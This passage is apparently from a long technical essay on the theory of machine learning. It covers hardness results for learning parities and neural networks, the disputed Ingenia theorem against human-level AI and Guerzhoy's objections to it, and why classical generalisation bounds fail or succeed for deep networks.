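Neither the two experiments nor the 2017 theorem proves that SGD can never learn large parities. The theorem's formal version assumes that each gradient arrives with a tiny arbitrary error. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026), Barzilai and Shamir call the formal link between statistical queries and SGD "tenuous". In the statistical query model an adversary may choose the errors, whereas in SGD the errors come from the random choice of examples. Barzilai and Shamir also cite work by Emmanuel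 Abbe and Colin Sandon in which SGD learns parities using a highly artificial network.

Barzilai and Shamir prove, without using statistical queries, that ordinary SGD on two-layer networks cannot learn certain periodic functions from a number of examples polynomial in the dimension. These functions extend parity to continuous inputs. The gradient signal is so weak that the weights move almost like a random walk, which in high dimensions rarely lines up with the few directions that matter. We therefore have good reason to expect standard networks to fail on large parities, but the claim that no gradient method can learn them is false. Parity also becomes much easier to learn when the training data include intermediate results, as section 9 explains.

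### Do natural-looking inputs remove the hardness?

The calculation for {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2} used the fact that bit 3 is 0 exactly half the time. Suppose instead that each bit is 1 with probability 10%. Any bit in the hidden subset of size 3 then agrees with the label 82% of the time, and any other bit only about 70%, so a learner can find the subset by checking one position at a time. For a subset of size 25, the difference shrinks to about 0.09 percentage points, but a learner could still detect it with roughly ten million examples, without searching through 10^14 candidates. Barak and colleagues mention several studies that successfully train networks on parity under favourable input distributions.

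Hardness might therefore depend on unusual inputs, such as perfectly balanced random bits, and disappear for more ordinary ones. The usual test case is the standard Gaussian distribution, in which each coordinate of the input is drawn independently from the same bell curve. The rule to learn is a small neural network with unknown weights, made of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and output zero for negative ones. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) cites an efficient algorithm for networks with one hidden layer, if the weight matrix is not close to degenerate.

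A second hidden layer changes this. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn all such networks of polynomial size on Gaussian inputs to small error. Under the cryptographic assumption that the learning-with-rounding problem is hard, they also ruled out every other polynomial-time algorithm.

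The proof uses the signs of a Gaussian input's coordinates as a uniformly random bit string, since each sign is a fair coin flip. A small ReLU network can approximate the signs, compute a hard function of them, and output nearly zero whenever a coordinate is too close to zero for its sign to be clear. Anyone with an efficient learner for these networks could use it on the original bit problem by attaching a random magnitude to each bit. The construction also works for other symmetric distributions with independent coordinates, provided they are not too concentrated around single values.

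The weights in such a construction are carefully chosen, so a small disturbance might destroy the hardness. Daniely and colleagues tested this with *smoothed analysis*, in which an adversary picks the network and random noise then shifts every parameter. They proved that networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU unit at the output remain hard to learn on Gaussian inputs, if a well-studied type of pseudorandom generator exists. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) shows that slight Gaussian noise in the labels makes even networks with one hidden layer hard to learn in general, assuming the hardness of a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

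*Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) claims a similar result for networks with two hidden layers, noise-free labels and uniformly distributed inputs, assuming only that lattice problems are hard in the worst case. If the result is right, an efficient learner for these randomly generated tasks would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for every instance of the lattice problems. The paper is a single-author preprint with a proof of well over a hundred pages, so it needs independent checking.

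These theorems show that a smooth and simple input distribution is not enough for efficient learning. They are less relevant to photographs. Gaussian inputs and photographs both have many numerical coordinates, and small networks can compute the labels in both cases. But Gaussian coordinates are independent, so a picture drawn this way looks like television static, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. The labelling rules also differ. A hard rule of the parity type might change the label whenever any one of 25 particular pixels crosses a threshold, so two almost identical photographs of the same seabass would often get different labels. Section 6 discusses the properties natural data have instead.

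### Inputs that an efficient program can generate

*Samplable PAC* learning is a compromise between fixing one distribution, which assumes too much about the environment, and allowing all distributions, which assumes too little. The learner must succeed on every distribution that an efficient program can generate from coin flips. This restriction seems mild, because every data source in nature satisfies it if computers can simulate physical processes efficiently.

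Learning can remain cryptographically hard even when efficient programs generate both the inputs and their labels. Random bits are easy to generate, and a pseudorandom function labels them efficiently, yet no efficient learner can predict the labels. *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems* (Blum, Furst and colleagues, 1993) proves a result in the opposite direction, that hard learning problems can be used to build a pseudorandom generator. It assumes a class of rules that no efficient learner can predict better than chance on average, where efficient programs generate both the rule and the inputs. In the simplest case, with uniform inputs, the generator uses some random bits to choose a rule and others as inputs, then outputs the inputs followed by their labels. If choosing a rule takes 128 bits and there are 1,000 inputs, each with a one-bit label, the output has 872 more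 bits than went in. Anyone who could distinguish it from truly random bits could also predict labels, contradicting the assumption.

A related result from the same paper is that if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient learner can succeed on average for every class of efficiently computable rules, provided that efficient programs generate the rules and the inputs. Secure cryptography is therefore possible if and only if some such tasks are hard to learn on average. The qualifier "on average" matters because a learner that fails on only a few rules does not meet the PAC definition, but those rules are no use for cryptography, since randomly chosen keys would almost never select them.

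*Samplability Makes Learning Easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, ITCS 2026) examines how much easier learning becomes when the distribution must be samplable. Its first theorem gives a class of rules that requires exponentially many examples in standard PAC learning but only polynomially many examples, and polynomial time, in samplable PAC learning.

The construction uses an *evasive set* H, a very large set of inputs. A program of moderate size may have a few members of H built into it, but it cannot generate a wide variety of them. The class consists of all rules that output "no" outside H and anything inside it. Its VC dimension equals the size of H, which is exponential. Under a samplable distribution, however, inputs from H are either rare or mostly repeats of a few members, so a learner that memorises the labels it has seen and otherwise predicts "no" will make few mistakes.

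The rules in this class can't be computed efficiently, which makes the example somewhat artificial. The second theorem gives a class of efficiently computable rules that takes more than polynomial time to learn in standard PAC but only polynomial time in samplable PAC. It assumes that one-way functions exist and that some evasive set is easy to recognise but hard to sample. The second assumption is new and unproven, and proving it would prove that P ≠ NP. Blanc and colleagues show that both assumptions hold in an idealised setting where all programs have access to the same random function.

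Some of the distributions behind standard lower bounds may never occur in real data because no efficient process can produce them. Blanc and colleagues consider efficient samplability only a minimum requirement for real data. It does not explain why photographs are easier to learn from than coded messages, since efficient programs can generate both.

### Hard families with easy members

The *satisfiability problem* (SAT) is a classic example, from outside learning, of a hard family that contains easy cases. The input is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. SAT is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance.

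If no condition has more than two parts, the problem is called 2-SAT. "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true, and if B is false, A must be true. A program can follow these implications from one variable to the next. The conditions contradict each other exactly when, for some variable, assuming it true forces it to be false and assuming it false forces it to be true. The program can check this in time proportional to the length of the list. Every 2-SAT instance is also a SAT instance, so a timetabling office whose conditions have at most two parts has a tractable problem even though SAT is NP-complete.

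A *worst-case* hardness claim about SAT is that every efficient algorithm fails on some instance. An *average-case* hardness claim is that every efficient algorithm fails on a substantial share of instances drawn from a specified distribution. Only an average-case claim implies anything about instances from a particular source, and only if the source matches that distribution.

In learning, the inputs and the rule can each be the worst possible or drawn at random. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) points out that PAC learning mixes the two, since the learner must cope with the worst rule in the class but needs only high average accuracy over the inputs. The hardness claims in this section compare as follows.

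| Claim | Inputs | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formulae and automata, Kearns and Valiant | any distribution | any in the class |
| Two hidden layers, Chen and colleagues | Gaussian | any in the class |
| Smoothed networks, Daniely and colleagues | Gaussian | any in the class, then random noise |
| Large parities with noisy labels | uniform bits | random subset |

Some of these results apply to typical cases as well as the worst case. Cryptographic proofs usually establish more than the PAC definition requires, because keys are random and a typical key must be hard to break. A typical pseudorandom function is therefore hard to learn, as is a typical large parity with noisy labels. Real tasks can still be learnable because they do not arise in the way that cryptographic keys are chosen. This distinction matters for a claimed proof about human-level AI, which Section 4 examines.

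### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. In a common simplified model, the chain is a string of beads on a grid. Some beads repel water, and the task is to find the fold in which as many of these as possible touch each other. This problem is NP-hard, as are several other general versions of protein folding. Yet AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the structures of many natural proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements do.

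These facts are compatible because natural proteins are not arbitrary chains. A protein that does not fold reliably is usually useless, so natural selection tends to remove it. Many of the surviving proteins are related and share a limited number of basic shapes. AlphaFold learned from a large collection of known structures and compares each new sequence with its evolutionary relatives, which provide clues that an arbitrary chain lacks. Its predictions are generally less reliable for proteins with few known relatives.

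Evolution produced today's proteins over billions of years and eliminated most of the failures. The proteins that remain show that some chains fold reliably, but neither they nor this success shows that an efficient method could predict the fold of every possible chain.

The NP-hardness theorem means that, unless P = NP, every efficient algorithm for the bead model gives a wrong answer for some chain. High accuracy on natural proteins doesn't refute this, because it doesn't show that an algorithm is correct for all chains, including those designed to be difficult. The theorem is also about how running time grows as chains get longer without limit, whereas most natural proteins have at most a few thousand amino acids. Before 2020, it would have been equally wrong to infer from the theorem that nobody could predict the structures of natural proteins.

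## Has it been proved that human-level AI cannot be learned from data?

As with protein folding, a hardness theorem about AI may not apply to the cases that matter in practice. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims a formal proof, called the Ingenia theorem, that creating human-level AI by machine learning is intractable. Under a standard assumption, the theorem shows that no efficient method can learn every environment of a certain broad kind, but not that human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

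The paper replies to AI companies and researchers who describe human-level AI as inevitable and close. Van Rooij and colleagues, who are cognitive scientists, computer scientists and philosophers, accept the idea that thinking is computation. They argue that many people wrongly infer from it that engineers can build a thinking machine in practice.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The theorem is named after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D, and each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contain no measurement errors or sampling bias. Ingenia can freely use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet.

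Van Rooij and colleagues assume that thinking is computation, so some program that produces human behaviour must exist. They allow this program to be fast, so any difficulty must lie in finding it or another program that behaves similarly. Real engineers have worse data and fewer methods than Ingenia, so van Rooij and colleagues regard the difficulty of Ingenia's task as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one.

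In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n bits and a behaviour is a string of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might display in situation s. Ingenia's program has to fit into K bits of memory, and its programming language must be able to express at least feedforward neural networks, logical circuits or finite-state machines. In the terms of section 1, D is the environment, Ingenia's method is the learner, and the programs of up to K bits are the hypothesis class. The problem *AI-by-Learning* is then as follows. Given K and a way of sampling from D, find a program A of at most K bits such that, with probability at least δ(n) over the sampling,

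Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is chance level, the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. δ(n) is a probability of success, not of failure as in PAC learning. Both δ(n) and ε(n) only have to be *non-negligible*, which means that for some fixed d they are at least 1/n^d once n is large.

This is a very low threshold. Suppose situations have 1,000 bits, half of all behaviours are human-like in each situation, and d is 1. A method then succeeds if one attempt in a thousand produces a program that is right 50.1% of the time. A low threshold makes an intractability result stronger, because the result rules out even this level of success.

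### From Perfect-vs-Chance to AI-by-Learning

The proof starts from another problem, *Perfect-vs-Chance*, which has no special connection with human thought. The input is a number k and a way of sampling n-bit strings with yes-or-no labels. One of two cases is certain to hold:

- some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or
- no program of at most k bits, however slow, is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

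The task is to decide which case holds. If c is 1/2 and the strings have 10,000 bits, the best program in the second case beats a coin toss by less than one part in 10^30.

The two cases are hard to tell apart because there are about 2^k programs to try, and failing to find a pattern does not show that none exists. The outputs of the pseudorandom functions in section 3 also look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 theorem, which implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

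They then show that an efficient method for AI-by-Learning would make Perfect-vs-Chance easy. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the only human-like behaviour in that situation, so that chance level is 1/2, and set K = k. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the learning method many times, each time on newly drawn examples, and keep the resulting programs.
2. Test every program on further examples and count its correct answers.
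3. Answer "perfect" if the best program is clearly right more than half the time, and "chance" otherwise.

Suppose the method produces a program with at least 51% accuracy in one run out of ten whenever a perfect program exists. The probability that fifty runs all fail is then about 0.5%. Testing each program on 200,000 examples reliably distinguishes 51% accuracy from 50%, so in the first case the procedure nearly always outputs "perfect". In the second case, no program of the permitted size is noticeably better than a coin toss, so whatever the method returns fails the test and the procedure outputs "chance". For other non-negligible values of δ(n) and ε(n), the numbers of runs and tests change but remain polynomial.

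If the learning method runs in polynomial time, so does the whole procedure, which contradicts Hirahara's theorem. Therefore, no efficient method for AI-by-Learning can exist. Like the other hardness results, this one depends on an unproven assumption. In this case, the assumption is that no efficient randomised algorithm solves NP-hard problems, which most computer scientists believe.

The argument depends on the limit on program size. In the second case, a program of more than k bits may still predict the labels well, so a method that was free to return longer programs could beat a coin toss in both cases, and we could not use its success to tell them apart. As van Rooij and colleagues state it, the theorem shows that it is hard to find a good program within a size limit that may be only just large enough. Engineers often have memory to spare, but this is not a serious weakness, because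 the cryptographic results in section 3 also rule out larger predictors, under the stronger assumption that one-way functions exist. Either way, it is reasonable to accept that some environments have a compact perfect predictor that no efficient method can find.

### Why existing AI does not count as a counterexample

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They also conclude that it will not reproduce even one coherent capacity of a mind, such as language, reasoning or perception, because people can use each of these in an unlimited range of situations. They think engineers can at best produce "decoys" that look human-like.

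Van Rooij and colleagues expect readers to find this surprising, given how well existing systems perform. They explain that intractability concerns how quickly a problem gets harder as n grows, so a method may work for simple situations, where n is small, and still fail when n is larger. They add that every existing AI system came from a procedure that either finished in a reasonable time or was stopped early. If the learning problem is intractable, such a procedure cannot have solved it, so the system must make errors in exponentially many situations. They argue that people overlook these errors because their tests are too easy, or because developers present an improvement on earlier systems as if it were accuracy. They cite studies in which models of vision, speech and language looked human-like at first and then failed more rigorous tests.

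The same reasoning leads them to reject a piecemeal approach. If engineers could efficiently model each part of human thought and efficiently put the parts together, they could efficiently model the whole, which the theorem is supposed to exclude. At least one of the two steps must therefore be intractable.

All of this assumes that the theorem applies to human behaviour. The failed tests are evidence about the systems that researchers examined, and would be just as interesting without a theorem, but they cannot establish that every future system will fail. Van Rooij and colleagues also advise anyone whose AI seems very human-like to conclude that the tests were not critical enough. If this advice were followed strictly, no test result could count against their view, so the case for their view depends mainly on the proof.

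### Two distributions called D

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, makes the most detailed objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). Guerzhoy argues that the meaning of D changes during the proof. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour in human situations, but in the reduction it is any distribution that an efficient program can sample. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem, published a version of the objection in 2026.

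Suppose a method learns human behaviour perfectly and can learn nothing else. If the three-step procedure uses this method on a Perfect-vs-Chance problem whose labels follow a hidden cryptographic rule, the method returns useless programs, and the procedure outputs "chance" although a perfect program exists. This error doesn't contradict the assumption about the method, which was only supposed to work on human data. Hirahara's theorem therefore does not rule out such a method.

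The proof reaches a contradiction only if the method works on every samplable distribution. Guerzhoy points out that the appendix of the 2024 paper includes this requirement, since the method there must learn "regardless of the distribution". The proof can then work, but AI-by-Learning becomes the general problem of learning any efficiently computable rule from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s to be intractable under standard assumptions. Guerzhoy's later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), likewise describes what remains of the theorem as the claim that some functions on samplable distributions are unlearnable.

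Requiring D to be samplable does not ensure that it resembles human behaviour. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has presented it as significant that the distributions in the proof are samplable and not completely arbitrary. But a simple program can generate strings that break every rule of grammar, or moves that break the rules of chess, and both are rare in human behaviour. As section 3 explained, the requirement also allows pseudorandom functions, which resemble encrypted messages more than ordinary human behaviour.

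The objection also undermines the claim that Ingenia's ideal conditions give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Clean data and free choice of method make the task easier than a real engineer's, but replacing human behaviour with an arbitrary samplable distribution may make it much harder. A program could learn to recognise seabass from rather blurred photographs from the river, but even sharp, correctly labelled ones would not help if a secret key determined the labels. Since van Rooij and colleagues changed the task in both ways, the difficulty of their version does not bound the difficulty of the real one.

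### ImageNet and the brightness of pictures

Guerzhoy supports his diagnosis with a *reductio ad absurdum*, arguing that the proof must be flawed because the same reasoning would also prove something false. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. If the photographs are called "situations" and their labels "behaviours", the rest of the proof, unchanged, would show that no efficient method can learn to classify ImageNet photographs better than chance. Yet a convolutional neural network, whose structure suits images, did so with great success in 2012.

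A defender could reply that intractability describes how the required computation grows, so no single collection of fixed size, such as ImageNet, can be intractable. Success on ImageNet would then be the kind that van Rooij and colleagues allow for small n. This reply has some force, because one network's performance on one collection does not show how the computation needed for image recognition grows as the pictures and the required distinctions become more complex.

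Guerzhoy has a simpler example without this weakness. The task is to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. This task exists for pictures of every size. Suppose a learner calculates the average brightness of each picture in its sample and sets its cut-off at the darkest one labelled "bright". It goes wrong only on bright pictures that are darker than this one. By the argument of section 1, about 460 labelled pictures are enough for an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence. This number is the same whether the pictures have a hundred pixels or a hundred million, and the running time grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

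The brightness task remains easy as n grows without limit, but the renamed proof would also imply that it is intractable. Pointing out that ImageNet has a fixed size therefore doesn't answer this example. The general problem allows arbitrary samplable distributions, so it includes both the brightness task and the cryptographic tasks, and it is hard because of the cryptographic ones. Guerzhoy compares this with the tractable 2-SAT problems of section 3.

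The proof also can't be defended by arguing that classifying pictures is a narrow task whereas human thought is general, because it doesn't use this distinction. The formal problem accounts for generality only by requiring that the programming language can express neural networks or something comparable. The ImageNet network meets this requirement because it is a feedforward network.

### Does domain-general behaviour rescue the claim?

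Van Rooij and Guest (2026) restate the theorem as an established result in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a review article published in June, and write that the sun will die before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning. In a footnote, they limit the theorem to human-level performance "in a domain-general sense" and accept that AI systems may predict what people do on well-circumscribed tasks. Radboud University's press release about the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, quotes van Rooij as saying that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". The article does not discuss Guerzhoy's objection, and no formal reply to him seems to have appeared by October 2026.

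People can respond to a one-word greeting, a page of instructions or a long novel, so for each length n there is a distribution D_n of human behaviour in situations of that length. This generality makes it meaningful to ask whether the resources needed to learn D_n grow polynomially with n, which would make little sense for a fixed set of photographs. But however varied human behaviour may be, it gives only one sequence of distributions, one for each n, while the theorem is about methods that must work for every samplable distribution at every n.

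Generality could bridge this gap if human behaviour included the hard problems. A person with enough paper can calculate a pseudorandom function by hand, so some human behaviour is probably as hard to predict as cryptographic output. But the formal threshold is an average over all situations. If 1% of situations in D required such calculations, a program that failed at all of them but otherwise behaved like a human would succeed 99% of the time, far above what the theorem is supposed to exclude. Nearly all human behaviour would have to be unpredictable for it to be intractable in the formal sense.

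A trivial program can meet the threshold. Suppose a program responds to every situation with "I don't know". People say this in reply to all kinds of questions, so it belongs to B_s for many situations s. If these situations make up 5% of D, the program is human-like 5% of the time. Chance level is close to zero if behaviours are strings of any length, because a random string is almost never something a person would say. The program therefore beats chance by nearly five percentage points, which more than meets the threshold as long as the share does not shrink as situations get longer. The required programming language does not exclude this program, since a language that can express complicated programs can also express trivial ones.

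AI-by-Learning as formally stated therefore appears to be easy on real human data. But nobody would call this program human-like, so a threshold just above chance is far too low to represent human-level AI, even though it strengthens the theorem for arbitrary distributions. A higher threshold would give a problem much closer to what van Rooij and colleagues have in mind. Their reduction would also prove that problem intractable for arbitrary distributions, since any method that met the higher threshold would also meet the lower one. It would not show whether the problem is intractable for the distributions that human behaviour produces.

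Children are another difficulty for the proof. If thinking is computation, a child's development is a computation that turns experience into human-level behaviour in about twenty years. Evolution has given children strong inductive biases, but Ingenia may use any method, with any biases. Children only have to cope with situations up to a certain size, so their success does not refute a claim about how the difficulty of learning grows with size. But an AI that coped with situations of the same size would be human-level.

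Guerzhoy also argues that if producing organisms with human-level language were intractable, then either their appearance on Earth was exponentially unlikely or P equals NP. He finds it easier to doubt the standard belief that P and NP differ. His own objection to the Ingenia theorem suggests a less drastic possibility, that the general problem is intractable but evolution did not face one of the hard cases. Evolution also had billions of years and a vast number of organisms. Its success shows that one physical process produced human-level language at that scale. This is compatible with P ≠ NP and does not show that engineers can do the same.

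The theorem does not specify how fast the number of steps needed for learning grows with the length of a situation's description, or the length at which learning becomes infeasible. It therefore cannot support a claim about the next few decades or the lifetime of the sun, even if D really were human behaviour. Such a claim would need an explicit lower bound on the number of steps for situations of ordinary human size. If the number of steps doubled with every additional bit, a 300-bit description would require about 10^90 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. At eight bits per character, 300 bits is fewer than 40 characters, so no method could learn to deal with a single line of text. Language models predict the next word after many pages of text far better than chance, so the number of steps needed to learn this cannot have grown so fast. The theorem is consistent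 with this slower growth.

### What a repaired theorem would have to show

Guerzhoy discusses three obstacles to repairing the proof. The first is that nobody has a mathematical definition of the distribution of human behaviour. A reduction would have to turn every instance of a known hard problem into a problem about human situations and behaviours, and nobody can prove that the result is correct without stating precisely what counts as human. Proving that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary in some relevant sense would also be enough, but Guerzhoy sees no sign of such a proof in the paper and considers human behaviour highly structured.

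A repaired proof could instead focus on a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn, such as the results of algorithms that people carry out. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is limited. If they use pen and paper, the data may include the intermediate steps they write down, which may make the task much easier. Removing these steps from the data can make the task artificial. An extreme example is the *one-time pad*, a method of encryption that combines a message with a secret random string of the same length. If the data contain the encrypted messages but not the strings, no learner can predict the messages, but this is of no interest for human-level AI. People may also mostly use algorithms already published as code. If that code is in the training data, imitation is probably tractable. A repaired proof would therefore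 need a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and interesting in itself.

The remaining obstacle to a proof is inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems of section 2 concern arbitrary problems, but a particular method may suit a particular environment very well, as convolutional networks suit photographs. A proof covering all present and future methods would have to show that none of them has the right bias for human behaviour. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody knows of such a bias and that nobody may ever find one. He also notes that the existing proof fails for another reason, before inductive bias comes up.

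If D is one fixed distribution, a theorem about every method also has the triviality problem described in section 2. Ingenia may use any conceivable method, including one that already contains a program for human behaviour, even if no engineer could recognise it.

A repaired theorem would thus need a family of environments, such as all the ways people might behave in different possible societies. The family could not include codes that no human society would ever produce. The theorem would then have to show that learning is hard for typical members of this family, or at least for members like our own society, and not just for one strange member. Its standard of success would have to exclude constant answers such as "I don't know" while still accepting ordinary people, who also make mistakes. To rule out human-level AI within a certain period, it would also need actual numbers for the data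 and computation required.

Alternatively, a theorem could cover only certain learning methods. One could try to prove that gradient descent on a particular kind of network fails on a precisely described family of human-like tasks. Section 3 described similar results for large parities and certain periodic functions. Such a theorem would be weaker, because it would not cover methods that nobody has invented yet, but it might be possible to prove.

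Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-level AI can be learned from data. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that human-level AI is inevitable, and he accepts that human behaviour may be intractable to learn. In his 2026 paper, he expects that if a system with human-level language ever appears, it will be demonstrated before anyone proves it is possible.

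## Do the proven bounds match what real systems do?

Engineers built networks that recognise photographs before anyone could prove that such networks would work on new photographs. Since 2017, researchers have computed guarantees for particular trained networks, so we can compare proven error rates with measured ones. Guarantees that depend only on the hypothesis class give error rates far above the measured ones, and a simple experiment shows that a better proof could not fix this.

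### Networks that fit random labels

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 pictures for training. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the training labels with random ones and trained standard image networks with 1.2 to 1.7 million parameters on them. One of these, a small version of the Inception network, learned every random label but classified only 9.78% of new pictures correctly, about the same as random guessing. With the correct labels and no regularisation, the same network again learned the whole training set, but it classified 85.75% of new pictures correctly. Random labels lengthened the training only by a small factor. On ImageNet, a larger network memorised 95.2% of a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

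The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same hypothesis class, algorithm and images, but the gap between training error and true error was about 90 percentage points with random labels and 14 with real labels. A distribution-free bound on this gap, computed from the hypothesis class and the number of examples, must hold in both cases, so it must be at least about 90 points. For the real labels, it therefore cannot guarantee an error below 90%, which is chance level.

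*Rademacher complexity*, a finer measure of the class, still gives a vacuous bound for these networks. It measures how closely the best member of the class can match random labels on the actual training inputs, and here it is close to 1, its maximum.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether regularisation confines training to a much simpler class in practice. They switched off two common regularisers, one that keeps the weights small and one that crops the pictures at random, and the Inception network's accuracy on new pictures fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. With the weight regulariser on, most of the networks could still fit random labels, although AlexNet could not. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that these networks do not have a simple class even in an effective sense. If they did, they could not have avoided errors on random labels during training.

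The title of the 2016 paper calls for "rethinking generalization". *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that no rethinking was needed, because an inductive bias can work without excluding any member of the class, and theories that allow for this have existed for decades. Both papers are compatible with the finding that a bound based on the class alone is vacuous here. They disagree about how much of the older theory depended on such bounds.

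### Can uniform convergence explain the results?

After 2016, many theorists tried to replace the full class with the much smaller set of predictors that training reaches. They usually described this set by the size of the weights or by how far the weights move during training. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two such bounds on five-layer networks that classify handwritten digits. As the number of training examples m grew, the measured error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With 16 times as many examples, the error would fall by about 70% while the bounds became more than six times larger. In these tests, training updated the weights after every example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

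Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to *uniform convergence*, the method behind nearly all these bounds. A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between sample error and true error for all predictors in a set at once. They constructed a case where such a bound fails even if the set contains only accurate predictors that the algorithm returns.

In their example, each input has a short informative part that determines the label, followed by many coordinates of random noise. A linear classifier takes one gradient step on each training example. With 1,000 examples, a million noise coordinates and the paper's scaling, the informative part of any input adds 4 to the classifier's output in the correct direction. Training also leaves a trace of each example's noise in the weights. A new input has unrelated noise, which typically changes the output by about 1 in either direction, so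 the classifier mislabels about 4 in 100,000 new inputs. The noise in a training example matches the trace it left, which adds another 32 in the correct direction.

If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training sample, the new sample is exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric. But the classifier gets every example in it wrong, because its output toward the correct label is now about 4 − 32 = −28. A uniform convergence bound has to cover the gap between this 100% error and the classifier's true error, which is almost zero, so the bound cannot be much below 100%.

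The same thing happened with a trained network. Nagarajan and Kolter generated points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a wide two-layer network to tell the spheres apart. It did well on new points. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and relabeled it to match. The network misclassified all of the moved points, even when there were about 60,000 of them. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that deep networks generally learn a simple boundary with many tiny irregularities around the training examples, and that these irregularities rarely affect new inputs.

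They do not claim that uniform convergence always fails. Their argument does not rule it out for networks trained with explicit regularisation, and it applies only to bounds that limit the difference in both directions. Two later papers get around this obstacle. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, bound the error of a trained predictor through a substitute that fits the sample less closely but belongs to a class where uniform convergence works. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, compare only predictors that fit the sample perfectly. This would remove the problem in the noise example, since the classifier does not fit the reversed sample. Koehler and colleagues claim that their result explains good generalisation "at least in some settings", but they prove it for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, so the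 guarantee does not cover photographs.

### Paying for description length

Another approach lets the bound depend on the trained model. The counting argument in section 1 divided the permitted failure probability δ equally among the members of the class. Suppose instead that we fix a code before seeing the data. The code assigns each predictor h a codeword of K bits, and no codeword is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−K) over all predictors is at most 1, so we can give each predictor the share δ · 2^(−K), which is larger for predictors with shorter descriptions.

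For one fixed predictor and m i.i.d. examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than t to e^(−2mt²). Setting this equal to the predictor's share gives

e^(−2mt²) = δ · 2^(−K), and hence t = √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

The shares add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor therefore satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

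Because this holds for all predictors at once, it also holds for the one that training returns, however the training found it.

ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images. With δ = 0.05, a 400,000-bit model has a gap of at most about 0.34, or 34 percentage points. For 25 million uncompressed 32-bit parameters, the formula gives a bound of about 15, or 1,500%, which is vacuous. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points, the model would have to be compressed to about 8,650 bits, slightly more than one kilobyte. The bound is tighter if the training error is close to zero. For a 400,000-bit model that makes no mistakes on the training images, the method of section 1 with unequal shares gives about 0.23 instead of 0.34.

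This bound is compatible with the random-label experiment. The 50,000 random labels in CIFAR-10 contain about 166,000 bits of information. A network that fits them all can reproduce the labels from the pictures, so on average its description must be at least that long. The formula then gives an upper bound on the gap of at least 107%. More data would not help, because K would grow in proportion to m. With real labels, a much shorter description may be enough, as section 6 discusses. The theorem holds for any data distribution, but the environment affects K and the training error, and so determines whether the bound is informative.

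*PAC-Bayes* bounds generalise this idea by replacing the code with a probability distribution P over predictors, also fixed before anyone sees the data. The learner returns a second distribution Q, and the term K ln 2 becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, a measure of how much they differ. If Q is concentrated on a single predictor with probability 2^(−K) under P, the divergence is K ln 2, as before. A broad Q can have a much smaller divergence, because a network that tolerates small changes in its weights does not need them specified precisely.

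### Bounds for image networks

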